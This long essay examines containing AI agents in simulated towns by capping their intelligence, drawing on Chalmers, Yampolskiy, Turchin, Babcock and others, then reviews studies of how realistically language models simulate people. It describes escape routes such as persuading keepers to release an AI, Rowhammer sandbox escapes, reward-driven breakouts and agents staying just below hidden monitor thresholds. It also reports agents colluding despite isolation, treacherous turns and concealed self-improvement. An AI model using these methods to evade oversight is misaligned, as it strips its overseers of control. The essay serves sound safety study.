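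Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards for markets where AI agents trade with one another. The main layer is the design of the market. Agents would reach outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check their outputs before anything affected the real world. Every agent would have a permanent identity traceable to a legal owner. Before a risky task, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Small taxes on transactions would discourage agents from flooding the market with messages.

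The same layer includes limits on collective ability. Barriers between parts of the market would stop an agent that runs code from directly contacting one that has access to data. "Dynamic capability caps" would restrict or quarantine agents in response to warning signs, such as an agent monopolising computing power or rapidly creating other agents, or a sudden jump in test scores. In an emergency, operators could slow all communication between agents.

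The remaining layers cover individual agents, monitoring and the law. Each agent would have to resist manipulation and shut down reliably when told to. Monitors would map which agents work together and look for a stable, closely connected "intelligence core". They would keep their thresholds secret, because agents that knew them might stay just below them. Governments and insurers would add liability rules, risk-based premiums and measures against any group that accumulated too much power.

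As Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, the layers make a robust defence only if they fail for largely different reasons. If one model runs the traders, the monitors and the AI judges that decide whether a contract has been fulfilled, a trick that works on one may work on all of them. Many of the measures are still undeveloped, and the paper is a proposal without experiments.

It does note that regulators may find it easier to observe and slow dealings between agents than to understand the reasoning inside one powerful system. This possible advantage of groups depends on agents using channels the operators can see. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 uncapped agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated anyway and together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

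### Capping the population as well

A defender of caps can reply that operators could also limit the number of residents, their communication and how long the simulation runs. Each limit reduces some of the risk but also removes something that makes the town a society.

If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 per agent, the operators can run about 100 agent-years while keeping the total risk to 1%. That allows ten residents for ten years, or all 1,000 for about five weeks. Even Agentopia's 100 agents over 10 years would total 1,000 agent-years, ten times the limit, and carry a 9.5% risk. A five-week run may be long enough to study shopping habits, but it is too short to study how residents grow up, inherit businesses or change a town's customs.

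Operators can fill a simulated town by simulating most of its people only superficially. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell notes that large populations are fairly easy to fake to some degree, and that even a world with one real agent could be useful for testing. That agent's treatment of others might still reveal its character. But the town would no longer show how real groups behave, because most of the people in it would be following a script. If the operators use a powerful model to play the crowd convincingly, they put that model's abilities back on the host.

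Limiting communication mainly makes it harder for agents to combine their skills. Suppose the operators divide the town into 100 villages of ten people and prevent all contact between villages. The chance that at least one village has all three of the skills in the earlier example is about 8%, compared with 99.99% for the connected town. The chance that somebody finds a flaw alone is still 99.995%, because the number of agent-years hasn't changed. The divided town is also less realistic, because it can't have a common market, a general election or a rumour that spreads beyond ten people.

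The barriers also have to cover the software behind the residents, because agents in separate worlds aren't isolated if they have a common memory. To save computer memory, Cannell suggests running copies of the same mind in parallel, and splitting 100 copies among 100 worlds so that they don't meet. Each copy would then learn almost 100 times faster than expected, because the copies would share most of what they learned.

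Operators could instead restart the town every simulated year and erase what the residents had learned. This would stop discoveries from accumulating, but it wouldn't change the number of attempts, and it would also stop the residents from building lasting institutions. Running the town in real time would give the staff seven years, rather than two days, before the risk of a discovery reached 50%, but simulating a century would then take a hundred years.

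Limits that apply only after a warning sign would interfere less with ordinary life, and the dynamic caps in *Distributional AGI Safety* could serve as a model. But a healthy society produces similar signs: births add new agents, a good school raises test scores, and a successful merchant accumulates resources. Operators who set the triggers low will keep interrupting the growth they built the town to observe, while setting them high may let a group of residents become dangerous before anything stops it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that how open an agent economy should be will probably vary by sector, with closed testing first where the risks are higher. Operators of simulated towns could similarly begin with a small, closed population and enlarge it in stages, although each enlargement would change the conditions under which they had tested the previous population.

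## Limited agents compared with one superintelligent system

Operators who can't safely enlarge their town might consider replacing it with one superintelligent system, kept in a sealed room and asked for whatever the residents were supposed to provide. Bostrom's discussion of stunting concerns this kind of system, as does much of the later writing on containment. Containing such a system and containing 1,000 capped residents are both hard, but largely for different reasons.

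| Point of comparison | One superintelligent system | 1,000 capped residents |
|---|---|---|
| Who is cleverer | The system | The keepers, if the cap holds |
| What the keepers must control | One system and any copies or helpers it makes | Every resident, any group they form, and the host |
| Cost of one failure | Possibly everything | Usually limited, unless the agent loses its cap outside |
| Chance to correct errors | Perhaps none | Usually good |
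| Useful work left | Little, if the keepers restrict its output enough to feel safe | Roughly what people could do, in a form that people can check |
| Whether competitors accept the limit | Unlikely, since a freer system is more useful | Likely only where more capable agents bring no advantage |

### Yampolskiy's either-or argument

Yampolskiy claims that either AI containment is possible or we could escape from the simulation we may be living in. His argument treats our universe as a box around any AI we build. If no box can hold an AI for good, the AI will eventually escape the universe too, and it can help us follow. If we could never get out even with its help, then the universe would be a box that holds an AI, so containment would be possible.

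Yampolskiy's heading for this argument uses an exclusive "or", which is too strong. We might be able to both escape our simulation and contain AI, because one box may be secure and another not. The argument also depends on our being in a simulation. If we aren't, there is nothing to escape from, even if AI is impossible to contain. And a box that only the makers of a universe could build is of little use to a laboratory.

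Yampolskiy recognises this last difficulty, and his qualification is more relevant to intelligence caps than the argument is. A higher intelligence may be able to confine a lower one, but not the reverse. Simulators far cleverer than us could therefore have secured their software against humans, even though we can't contain a superintelligence permanently. They could lose that advantage if we built an AI that became cleverer than they are.

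That qualification is the main argument for capping the agents' capabilities. Operators can't make themselves superintelligent, but they can choose to confine something less intelligent than they are. Their relation to the town's residents is like the simulators' relation to us.

A keeper who is more intelligent than the prisoner can still fail to contain it. Prisoners escape from guards who are as intelligent as they are, and computer viruses with no intelligence get past expert defenders. A keeper's intelligence helps only if the keeper applies it to the gap the prisoner finds.

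The number of agents also matters. In an interview for the podcast The Great Simplification, recorded on 1 September 2026, Yampolskiy said that people have never managed to create a safe human, despite morals, ethics and lie detectors. We have been protected because all humans have about the same power, so a group can control any one person. A machine a million times smarter would end that protection. A cap at human level restores rough equality between individuals, but the residents would far outnumber the staff. Ten members of staff would be watching 1,000 residents who live 1,200 times faster than they do.

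### Chalmers on leakproof worlds

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) divides the ways of making AI safe into internal constraints on its abilities and values, and external constraints on its relations with us. He distinguishes three levels of intelligence: "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

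His main external constraint is to create AI and AI+ in a virtual world before giving them access to ours. In the ideal case, which he calls the leakproof singularity, the builders write that world's laws so that no action inside it can let anything out. AI+ systems might design better and better successors there until they reached AI++. People would watch and decide whether any of the systems were safe to release.

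Chalmers argues that a leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI that has no effect on us is neither useful nor interesting, and to have any effect, it must at least be observed. Once we observe it, information has left its world and begun to affect ours.

The observers will presumably also have some way to give the AI internet access or a body, and many of the benefits of AI+ may depend on using it. An AI+ that can talk to the observers can tell them that people will die in the coming days unless they release it to cure them. An AI++ could work out from human psychology which message would persuade them. If it has read human texts, it might not even need to talk to them, because it can behave in a way that leads them to release it.

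A leakproof world would therefore have to keep information from getting in as well as out. Its designers shouldn't communicate with the inhabitants or give them facts about humanity. But the design of the world reveals something about its designers, and Chalmers imagines an "unintelligent design" movement that studies the world for evidence of the designers' weaknesses. Even without such evidence, an AI++ might prepare in case designers exist. He concludes that a superintelligence that wants to leave a virtual world almost certainly will.

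He thinks the prospects are better for the early stages of AI and AI+. If there are no red pills and no communication, he thinks it is reasonable to expect that people can observe and control such systems for at least an initial period. He says building AI in even an imperfect virtual world is almost certainly safer than building it with a physical body.

The amount of information that gets out depends on how much the operators read. If each resident makes ten choices a day from a list of 19 actions, a full record of the century's choices can carry about 1.55 billion bits, or 194 megabytes. That is enough for a long appeal written for one particular reader. If the operators learn only whether the town was solvent at the end, they receive a single bit, which might mislead them but can't persuade them of anything complicated. This restriction would ruin most research, since nobody can use one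 bit to study how a custom spread.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers expects superintelligent simulators to run millions of universes unobserved, much as people leave programs running overnight, and to gather statistics at the end. They may well be able to prevent leaks from these simulations, and he thinks the greatest danger comes from observed ones.

The 2010 paper also considers worlds whose inhabitants' minds run outside the simulated physics, as they do in language-model towns. Inhabitants who examined their bodies would presumably find no brains, and would probably conclude that the mind is separate from matter. They would also find it harder to access and improve their own thinking. They could still build computers inside the world and develop AI on them, but the speed of the host computer would limit their progress. Chalmers suggests that this may not be a bad thing,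 since people could then study early systems without worrying about runaway improvement.

### Capacity-limited AI

One internal constraint that Chalmers briefly considers is to build AI that is good at certain tasks but lacks autonomy, such as a program that answers questions and has no goals of its own. He thinks such AI might pose fewer risks if a responsible person controlled it, and could be a useful first step towards less limited systems. But he isn't sure that anyone can build it, because the best path to intelligence may be through general intelligence. He also expects the approach to be unstable in the long run, because somebody will probably create AIs with human-like abilities eventually, if only by emulating a human brain, and once people enhance those AIs, the problem of autonomous AI returns.

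Unlike this kind of system, a capped resident has goals and makes its own plans. Chalmers's objection still applies, because the instability comes from what other people build. Running the town safely for its whole century would not make a superintelligence in another laboratory any less dangerous.

Another of Chalmers's proposals would suit a capped town better. The first AI systems would place a strong negative value on creating further AI systems, and people would study them before allowing a new generation with the same aversion. A cap on each resident's intelligence doesn't prevent residents from building something more intelligent than themselves, but this aversion would make them less likely to do so. Chalmers calls the proposal a "cautious intelligence explosion" and says it is very far from foolproof.

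### A proof that strict containment is not computable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) give a mathematical argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output, R(D). They call it containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and otherwise lets it act. The strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always answers correctly.

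The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Now take any program T with any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Harm humans.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T stops. T has no contact with the outside world, so running it harms nobody, and HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T stops. If the Harm procedure existed, anyone could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the Harm procedure can't exist.

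To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that has unlimited memory and can run any program. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the impossibility to every non-trivial property of what programs do, so no general procedure can determine whether a program is superintelligent.

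The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a perfect censor, which stops every harmful program and lets every harmless one run. Operators can avoid the problem if they accept stopping some harmless programs, most simply by stopping every program. The theorem also concerns programs in general, so someone might still prove a particular program safe. The proof doesn't depend on great intelligence either, since a web browser can also run other people's programs. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use their phones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war.

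### Whether the proof covers capped agents

Making a program small or unintelligent doesn't necessarily make its behavior easy to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. The complete rules for a machine with six working states fit into 58 bits, fewer than it takes to store the word "intelligence" as text. Yet the best six-state machine known when they wrote ran for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stopped.

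A limit on memory does exempt a program. A deterministic machine with N bits of memory has 2ᴺ possible configurations. If it is still running after 2ᴺ steps, it must have repeated a configuration, and it will go on repeating the same cycle for ever. An inspector could therefore run it for that long and find out whether it stops. The ceiling of 10 GB that Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed is 8 × 10¹⁰ bits, which allows

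2^(8×10¹⁰)

configurations, a number with about 24 billion digits. A computer that had checked 10¹⁷ of them every second since the Big Bang would have finished a number with only 35 digits. The exemption gives operators no practical check.

Finite memory does not distinguish capped agents from a superintelligence, since every real computer has it. A superintelligence might acquire more memory by acting on the world, whereas the operators of a sealed simulated town know its memory limit in advance. But if they let in live news, whoever inspects the simulation must also allow for everything the news might contain.

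Formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, works for highly restricted programs, and engineers use it in areas such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues say it can't help with superintelligence, because problems such as epidemics and climate change require programs without those restrictions. In the town, though, operators might be able to verify a simpler part of the system, the software that turns a resident's choice into one of 19 permitted actions. The proof would hold however intelligent the resident was.

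It would still assume that the hardware works as designed. Babcock and colleagues mention an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program corrupts a computer's memory by causing a hardware glitch. Attackers have carried it out from inside a JavaScript interpreter.

### The cost of a failure

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy says that superintelligence differs from ordinary computer security because there is no second chance when the risk is human extinction, whereas someone whose account is hacked can get a new password and credit card. He also says that the damage from a failure is proportionate to what the system can do.

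Capping an agent's intelligence can reduce both the likelihood of an escape and the harm that follows. A simulated grocer that escaped with only a real grocer's abilities might commit fraud, which people have long experience of dealing with. But some caps may not hold after an escape. The host machine imposes the limits on speed and working memory, so an agent that copies itself to a faster machine may be free of both, and could then run as thousands of copies. Operators therefore have to judge the potential harm by how capable the agent could become after escaping. That favours limiting the model's own abilities over running a strong model on slow hardware.

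Faults are easier to repair inside the town, where the staff can pause the simulation, make the fix and resume. Chalmers says that switching a simulation off altogether would be a form of genocide if its inhabitants are conscious. He suggests leaving them in isolation, or slowing the simulation down while people work on other systems in other worlds.

### What containment is for

Containment is most clearly useful for testing, but the tests can be dangerous. Babcock and colleagues imagine an AGI that has no wish for freedom and is trained only to get high scores in a Super Mario game. It learns to exploit a bug and sets its score to 2,147,483,647, the highest number the game can store. If the software that reads the score can handle larger numbers, the AGI can raise its score again by breaking out of the game and into the host. After two enormous rewards for escaping, it might next discover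 the internet and other games of Mario with low scores.

They also expect an AGI that knows about a test to want to pass it, even if it lacks the property being tested, and to want control of the test environment. It may therefore be unsafe to run the tests that would show whether testing is safe.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* proposes that developers use tests in a container to work towards systems that learn what humans value and let their creators find and fix mistakes. A system with both properties wouldn't need a container, but developers are very unlikely to produce one on the first attempt.

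The paper also has an engineering argument that supports caps. Its authors found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. They thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws easy enough for a human to find, but saw no reason to expect the patched products to hold a smarter-than-human intelligence. If they are right, builders have a reasonable chance of containing agents that are no better than people at finding flaws.

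Events in 2026 make that level look less safe. A few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Yampolskiy said in the Great Simplification interview that the incident confirmed a prediction he had published in 2012. The incident shows that existing models can reach the containment threshold of a real test environment. It doesn't show that caps fail, because nobody had capped those agents for containment. Yampolskiy added that developers used to test a system and then decide whether to deploy it, but a system may now be dangerous during the test.

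### Preventing a superintelligence and holding one

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) compares an AI box with a nuclear power station. Most of a station's defences are meant to prevent a runaway chain reaction, and the concrete building around the reactor is a much weaker protection against an explosion. Similarly, Turchin thinks limits and monitoring could prevent an AI from becoming superintelligent, but would probably not contain one that already was.

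An AI makes a "treacherous turn" when it decides to work against its owners. If it isn't yet superintelligent and wants to improve itself in secret, it has to find methods that are simple enough for it to invent but that observers won't notice. Making a model of itself to experiment on, for example, would more than double its use of computing power, which the staff might see. A cap on intelligence therefore works best with monitoring, because the cap leaves the agent fewer ways to hide what it is doing.

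Turchin also proposes using advanced AI as rarely as possible. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, people have a 90% chance of asking 1,000 questions without one. Extending the IQ scale for the sake of argument, he says that a question-answering AI with an IQ of 100 could run a billion times without being able to take over the world, while one with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once.

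A town can't limit its number of uses in this way. For the total risk to stay within 1%, an AI that answers 1,000 questions can have a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per question. The town's residents make 365 million decisions in a century, so the limit is about 1 in 36.5 billion per decision. To make the town as safe as the question-answering AI, capping the residents' intelligence must therefore make each decision about 365,000 times safer than each answer. That may be achievable, because a baker deciding when to open the shop has very little chance of causing a catastrophe, but nobody has measured the risk per decision or per answer.

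Turchin suggests that a safe and useful AI might have the ability of about ten people working together, and considers anything above the level of 1,000 people unsafe. He calls the figure of ten an intuitive bet, based on how many people a boss typically controls in a small organisation. A town of 1,000 human-level residents would reach his upper limit if they worked together perfectly, even though each resident would be well below it.

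Turchin lists around 30 ways to confine an AI. If each had a 90% chance of failing, independently of the others, they would all fail about 4% of the time. That figure is probably too low, because one supervisor with enough authority could switch off many of them at once. Turchin also cites the objection that a sufficiently powerful agent might get through every stage.

### Personal universes

Limiting the intelligence of a world's inhabitants need not limit the system that runs it. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes giving each person a separate simulated universe to avoid a problem in aligning AI with human values. Even if researchers could learn exactly what everybody wants, people's preferences would still conflict, and merging them would probably sacrifice some people's interests. With separate universes, one person could live as a king and another could choose danger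 and hardship, and the AI running each universe would have to satisfy only one person.

The plan still depends on superintelligence. Yampolskiy wants superintelligent AIs to act as the personal universes, and he is concerned about the superintelligence that would serve as the real world's "operating system" and allocate resources among the simulated ones. He thinks the real world should be easier to secure with most people out of the way, but he leaves the security of the computers to future work. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he says aligning this substrate is the only thing left to solve, but that would require solving the problem of controlling a superintelligence.

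Replacing the people with capped agents wouldn't change this. If a higher intelligence can confine a lower one, a superintelligent host would be very good at confining a town of ordinary residents, but nobody could confine the host. The cap would have moved the control problem from the residents to the host. Operators avoid this only if they can run the town on ordinary software and a model they could contain even when it isn't playing the residents.

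### Useful work and competition

Restricting what a superintelligence tells its keepers can make it safer but much less useful. Babcock and colleagues describe a proposal to let an AGI answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions. They consider this effective against an AGI that tries to persuade its keepers to release it, but say it would severely limit the AGI's usefulness. The answers to ten questions with four options each would convey at most 20 bits, too few to describe a new drug.

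Capped agents can be allowed to say more than a superintelligent system, partly because people can check more of what they say. In The Great Simplification interview, Yampolskiy contrasts a program that schedules flights with one that does new physics. Developers can test whether the scheduler ever books a departure after the traveller needs to arrive, but he sees no way to guarantee that what the physics program invents will be harmless. The work of a simulated town of capped agents is closer to scheduling flights, although for some purposes the cap would also remove the reason for running the town.

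Competitors may refuse to give up that value. Babcock and colleagues found earlier containment proposals too burdensome for competitive projects, so they classified measures by how much they burden developers. Light containment takes about as much effort as using a software library, medium containment makes development or performance noticeably worse, and heavy containment severely hinders the work. They thought light measures were enough for the research of 2016, but probably not for systems shown to be capable of improving themselves. Developers would therefore need the more burdensome measures when they had the most to lose by slowing down.

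Turchin points out that an AI in an effective box can't stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, so boxing gives an advantage to less careful projects. Chalmers's 2012 reply raises a similar problem for the "AI Nanny", AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposed system for preventing others from building AI smarter than humans until people understood the risks better. Because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same ability, Chalmers expects an ordinary AI at level n + 1 to exist by the time anyone finishes a nanny at level n. A capped system meant to protect the world from uncapped ones would also be less capable than they are.

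Chalmers also doubts Yampolskiy's earlier view that people should never release a confined AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. He thinks somebody will probably produce an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. A game studio has little reason to compete to build one first, because making its shopkeeper characters more intelligent wouldn't increase sales.

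### Not building superintelligence at all

Yampolskiy now thinks that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, a conclusion he said took him almost a decade to reach. In The Great Simplification interview, he compared the task to building a "perpetual safety machine", which must never make a mistake however advanced the AI becomes or whoever attacks it. He thinks boxing gains time and makes a system safer, but not safe. He wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence and considers a pause insufficient.

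Yampolskiy would have developers build narrow tools instead, such as a model that folds proteins but doesn't drive cars or play chess. That rules out the superintelligence in the sealed room, but it doesn't support the town either, because his tools could be superhuman at one job, whereas the town's residents have modest general abilities. He would also stop developers from training general systems on all the available data, which is roughly how they make the language models that run the simulated residents. Under such a ban, operators could perhaps keep their present models but might never get more capable general ones.

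Yampolskiy accepts that if one laboratory stops on its own, another will replace it, so all of them would have to stop together, under pressure from the United States and China. He was encouraged by a letter in which perhaps 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the government to make a slowdown possible. Chalmers expects that somebody will eventually build an unconfined system, which is a reason to doubt that a ban would last.

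Enforcing the ban would also require a way to recognise superintelligence, and Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for every program. Inspectors would have to rely on evidence such as test scores, computing power and training data. The town's operators have to use the same imperfect measures to set their cap.

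## Realism in simulations of people

A cap on intelligence meant to make simulated people realistic can be too low as well as too high, because they need to have human weaknesses in roughly the right proportions.

### What a simulation has to match

A simulation has fidelity for a purpose if it matches the people it represents closely enough on every measure that matters for that purpose. A game studio needs players to find its simulated characters convincing. A shop chain needs to know how many customers will buy a product, and a tutoring company may need to know what a particular pupil will get wrong.

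Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested whether the agents in their simulated village, Smallville, were believable (*Generative Agents*, 2023). They interviewed the agents about their memories, plans and reactions. Then 100 people compared the answers from four versions of each agent with answers a human had written for the same character. The agents weren't based on real people, so the test couldn't show whether anyone would actually behave as they did.

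A simulation can also predict individuals well but reproduce the population badly, or the reverse. Suppose 700 of 1,000 real townspeople would vote for a new bridge and 300 against it. A simulation in which everybody votes for the bridge predicts 70% of individuals correctly but gets the vote split badly wrong. A simulation that assigns the 700 votes for the bridge at random gets the split exactly right but predicts only about 58% of individuals correctly.

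Real models show the same tension. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) compared 20 models on 12 tasks, mostly drawn from records of economic games and personality surveys. Claude Opus 4.6 came third at predicting individuals and ninth at matching populations. Centaur, a model further trained on psychology experiments, came 18th at predicting individuals and second at matching populations. The leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53–70% of the human standard deviation, a measure of spread, while Centaur reproduced 93%.

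### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In one well-known game, a limit on reasoning clearly makes simulated players more realistic. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone else chooses at random, the average is about 50, so the best choice is 33. A player who expects the others to reason that far should choose 22, and one who goes a step further should choose 15. After k steps the choice is

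50 × (2/3)ᵏ

which approaches 0 as k grows. Unlimited reasoners who know that all the others are unlimited too will choose 0. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing alone.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play this version for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks a round. In the first round they chose 37 on average, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the choices were close to 33 or 22, and no more than a tenth fitted three or more steps of reasoning. The best choice would have been about 25, so a perfect reasoner who chose 0 would have lost.

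If the 1,000 residents of the hypothetical town are unlimited reasoners and expect the same of one another, they all choose 0, so their average is also 0, which is 37 too low. If the operators cap everyone at one step of reasoning, the average is 33, which is only 4 too low and reduces the error by about nine-tenths.

The capped town is still unrealistic because everybody chooses the same number. If half of the residents instead choose at random, a quarter reason one step and a quarter reason two, their average is about 39, and about 17% of them choose numbers above 67, compared with 10% of Nagel's subjects. This crude mixture resembles real people much better than any single cap could. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also concludes that a realistic spread requires agents with different specifications.

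The cap also has to let agents learn. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the average after each one. The most common depth of reasoning stayed at about two steps, but players now started from the last average instead of 50. If everyone did exactly this, an average of 36.7 would fall to 16.3, then 7.3, then 3.2. The actual fourth-round averages in Nagel's four groups ranged from 3.2 to 16.7. People who never think more than two steps ahead can therefore get close to the equilibrium through experience. The model in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* stayed at one level throughout and did not make the adjustments that lead people to contribute less and less to a shared fund.

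A language model's choice depends partly on who it thinks its opponents are. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) gave the game to 28 models. For 21 of them, mostly newer ones, the typical choice was 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. Kim considers this a sign of self-awareness, but a model could do the same if it expected people to reason less deeply than machines. If the town's residents ran on such models and believed their neighbours were human, their choices would average about 20 and vary too little to be realistic.

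Some older models would make more realistic townspeople. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically chose 50, Claude 3 Haiku 33 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 22, whoever their opponents were. People who reason zero, one and two steps ahead make these same choices. A group with equal numbers of the three models would average 35, close to the average of 37 among Nagel's subjects.

Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, estimated depth of reasoning in three games, including this one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often went deeper than human subjects, while ordinary models generally fell short of them. Kader and Lee also used a subtler account of human limits, in which players expect a mixture of less sophisticated opponents. With typical settings, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to choose at random and 60% to reason one step,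 and therefore chooses

2/3 × (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3) ≈ 27

which is closer to Nagel's winning number than 22 is.

Deeper reasoning does not guarantee that a model will win. Huang and colleagues had models play against recorded human players, and the best models won 17% of their sessions. One of these was GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. The much newer GPT 5.6 Sol won 10%.

### Do stronger models imitate people better?

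Researchers noticed early that a model's knowledge could make its imitation of people less realistic. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai used simulated participants to repeat a "wisdom of crowds" experiment, in which many people estimate a quantity and their errors partly cancel out. Larger models, and models with more training to do what people want, gave answers more accurate than people could plausibly give, an effect Aher and colleagues called "hyper-accuracy distortion". If every simulated participant gives the exact answer, the experiment can't show errors cancelling out.

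Newer models show a similar problem in strategy games. People choose equilibrium moves less often as games become more complex. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.44 between complexity and equilibrium play in humans, and −0.40 to −0.42 in several models. For GPT-OSS, a reasoning model that played close to perfectly, the correlation was only −0.18.

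More reasoning can make simulations of people more realistic, up to a point. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares models' judgements of 121 games with people's. Letting ordinary models reason in words brought their judgements closer to people's and to game theory, and more advanced reasoning models came closer still. But GPT-5 matched game theory better than OpenAI's o3 did and matched people less well. It was also hard to make GPT-5 behave like a novice.

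For cooperation and trust, however, the company that made a model explains more of its behavior than its size, generation or reasoning ability does, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) concludes from earlier comparisons that models divide money more fairly than people and cooperate more often. It proposes that models compute only the rational part of a decision and lack the correction that people add to it. This explanation fits the guessing game but is less convincing for the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. A purely self-interested player gives nothing, so a model that gives more than people do is not too rational in that sense, and capping its reasoning might not make it give less.

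Survey results favour larger models. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested how well 45 models could forecast the way a group's answers would divide among the options. In its simplest form, their score is

100 × (1 − E / E₀)

where E is the share of answers that would have to change for the forecast to match the people, and E₀ is the same figure for an even split. If people divide 70–30, an even split has an error of 0.2. A forecast of 60–40 has an error of 0.1 and scores 50. A forecast of 100–0 names the right majority but has an error of 0.3, so it scores −50.

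The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and most models scored below 20. Larger models scored higher, and scores correlated closely with results on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. But letting Claude reason before it answered lowered its score slightly, to 39.5. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on questions where most people agree and lowered them on questions where people are divided.

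Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used transcripts of experiments with 208,021 people to measure how much probability each model gave to what a participant did next. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, did better than the same models after further training to follow instructions or to reason. The average differences were small, at 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. But in the Qwen family the loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. The trained models' most likely answers also matched people's less often, which a drop in the variety of their answers would not explain.

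These two results are compatible. Hu and colleagues asked finished assistants to estimate percentages, as a pollster would, whereas Binz and colleagues tested whether models could predict one participant's next choice. A town's residents act one at a time, so the second test is closer to what its operators need. Operators might do better with a base model or a model trained on records of human choices. Centaur, which was trained on such records, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments outside its training data. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) also found that the best specialised decision models matched the spread of human choices in economic games better than language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons. The language models were better at clustering around the most common human answer.

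Specialised training improves simulations of populations more than simulations of individuals. When Huang and colleagues trained two general models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour, the models' match with populations improved by 46–63%, but their predictions of individuals improved by only 4–12%.

All of these tests involve fairly simple choices. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) studied longer interactions and distinguished a solver, which looks for the best move, from a sampler, which behaves as some plausible person would. Five agents bargained for up to 15 turns over a regulation, such as one deciding who loses power first in an electricity shortage, and an authority settled whatever they left open. Only one of 180 runs ended in agreement with reasoning switched off, and none of 135 did with it on.

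The reasoning agents could still look lifelike during a negotiation. In the electricity negotiations, those running on DeepSeek V3.2 softened their positions in 93% of runs, and no two runs followed the same path, but all 15 ended without agreement. Real American negotiations over regulations reach full consensus about a third of the time. When agents wrote short running notes on concessions and open issues, those from two model families reached agreement in 84 of 90 runs, which is also suspiciously uniform. Giving them the same notes ready-made had no effect. Andric had no human players in these scenarios, so nobody knows the right rate of agreement, but a cap on reasoning would clearly not have made these agents realistic.

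### Simulating 1,052 real people

Operators can also try to make residents more realistic by telling the model much more about the people it plays. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these measures two weeks later, which showed how consistent each person was over time. A later version of the work has Claude Opus 5.5 play each person without seeing that person's answers to the test questions.

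| Measure | Given only demographic facts | Given interview and surveys | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers matched | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% on retest |
| Correlation with personality scores | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 on retest |
| Average error in game choices, on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 on retest |
| Spread of survey answers, relative to people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

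Always choosing the most common survey answer would have matched 59.3% of responses, so the model gained almost no information about individuals from their age, sex, race and politics. Binz and colleagues similarly found that adding facts such as a participant's age and education hardly changed their models' predictions. The interviews helped a great deal with opinions. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each transcript at random, the match for interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

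Biographical detail made no measurable difference in the games, where predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. With or without it, the simulated people leaned too far towards whatever earned the most money. Training another model on other participants' answers didn't reduce the overall distortion either. It made the simulated people contribute too much instead, and nearly all of them gave the same answer. A detailed biography therefore can't replace a realistic limit on how well a simulated person calculates.

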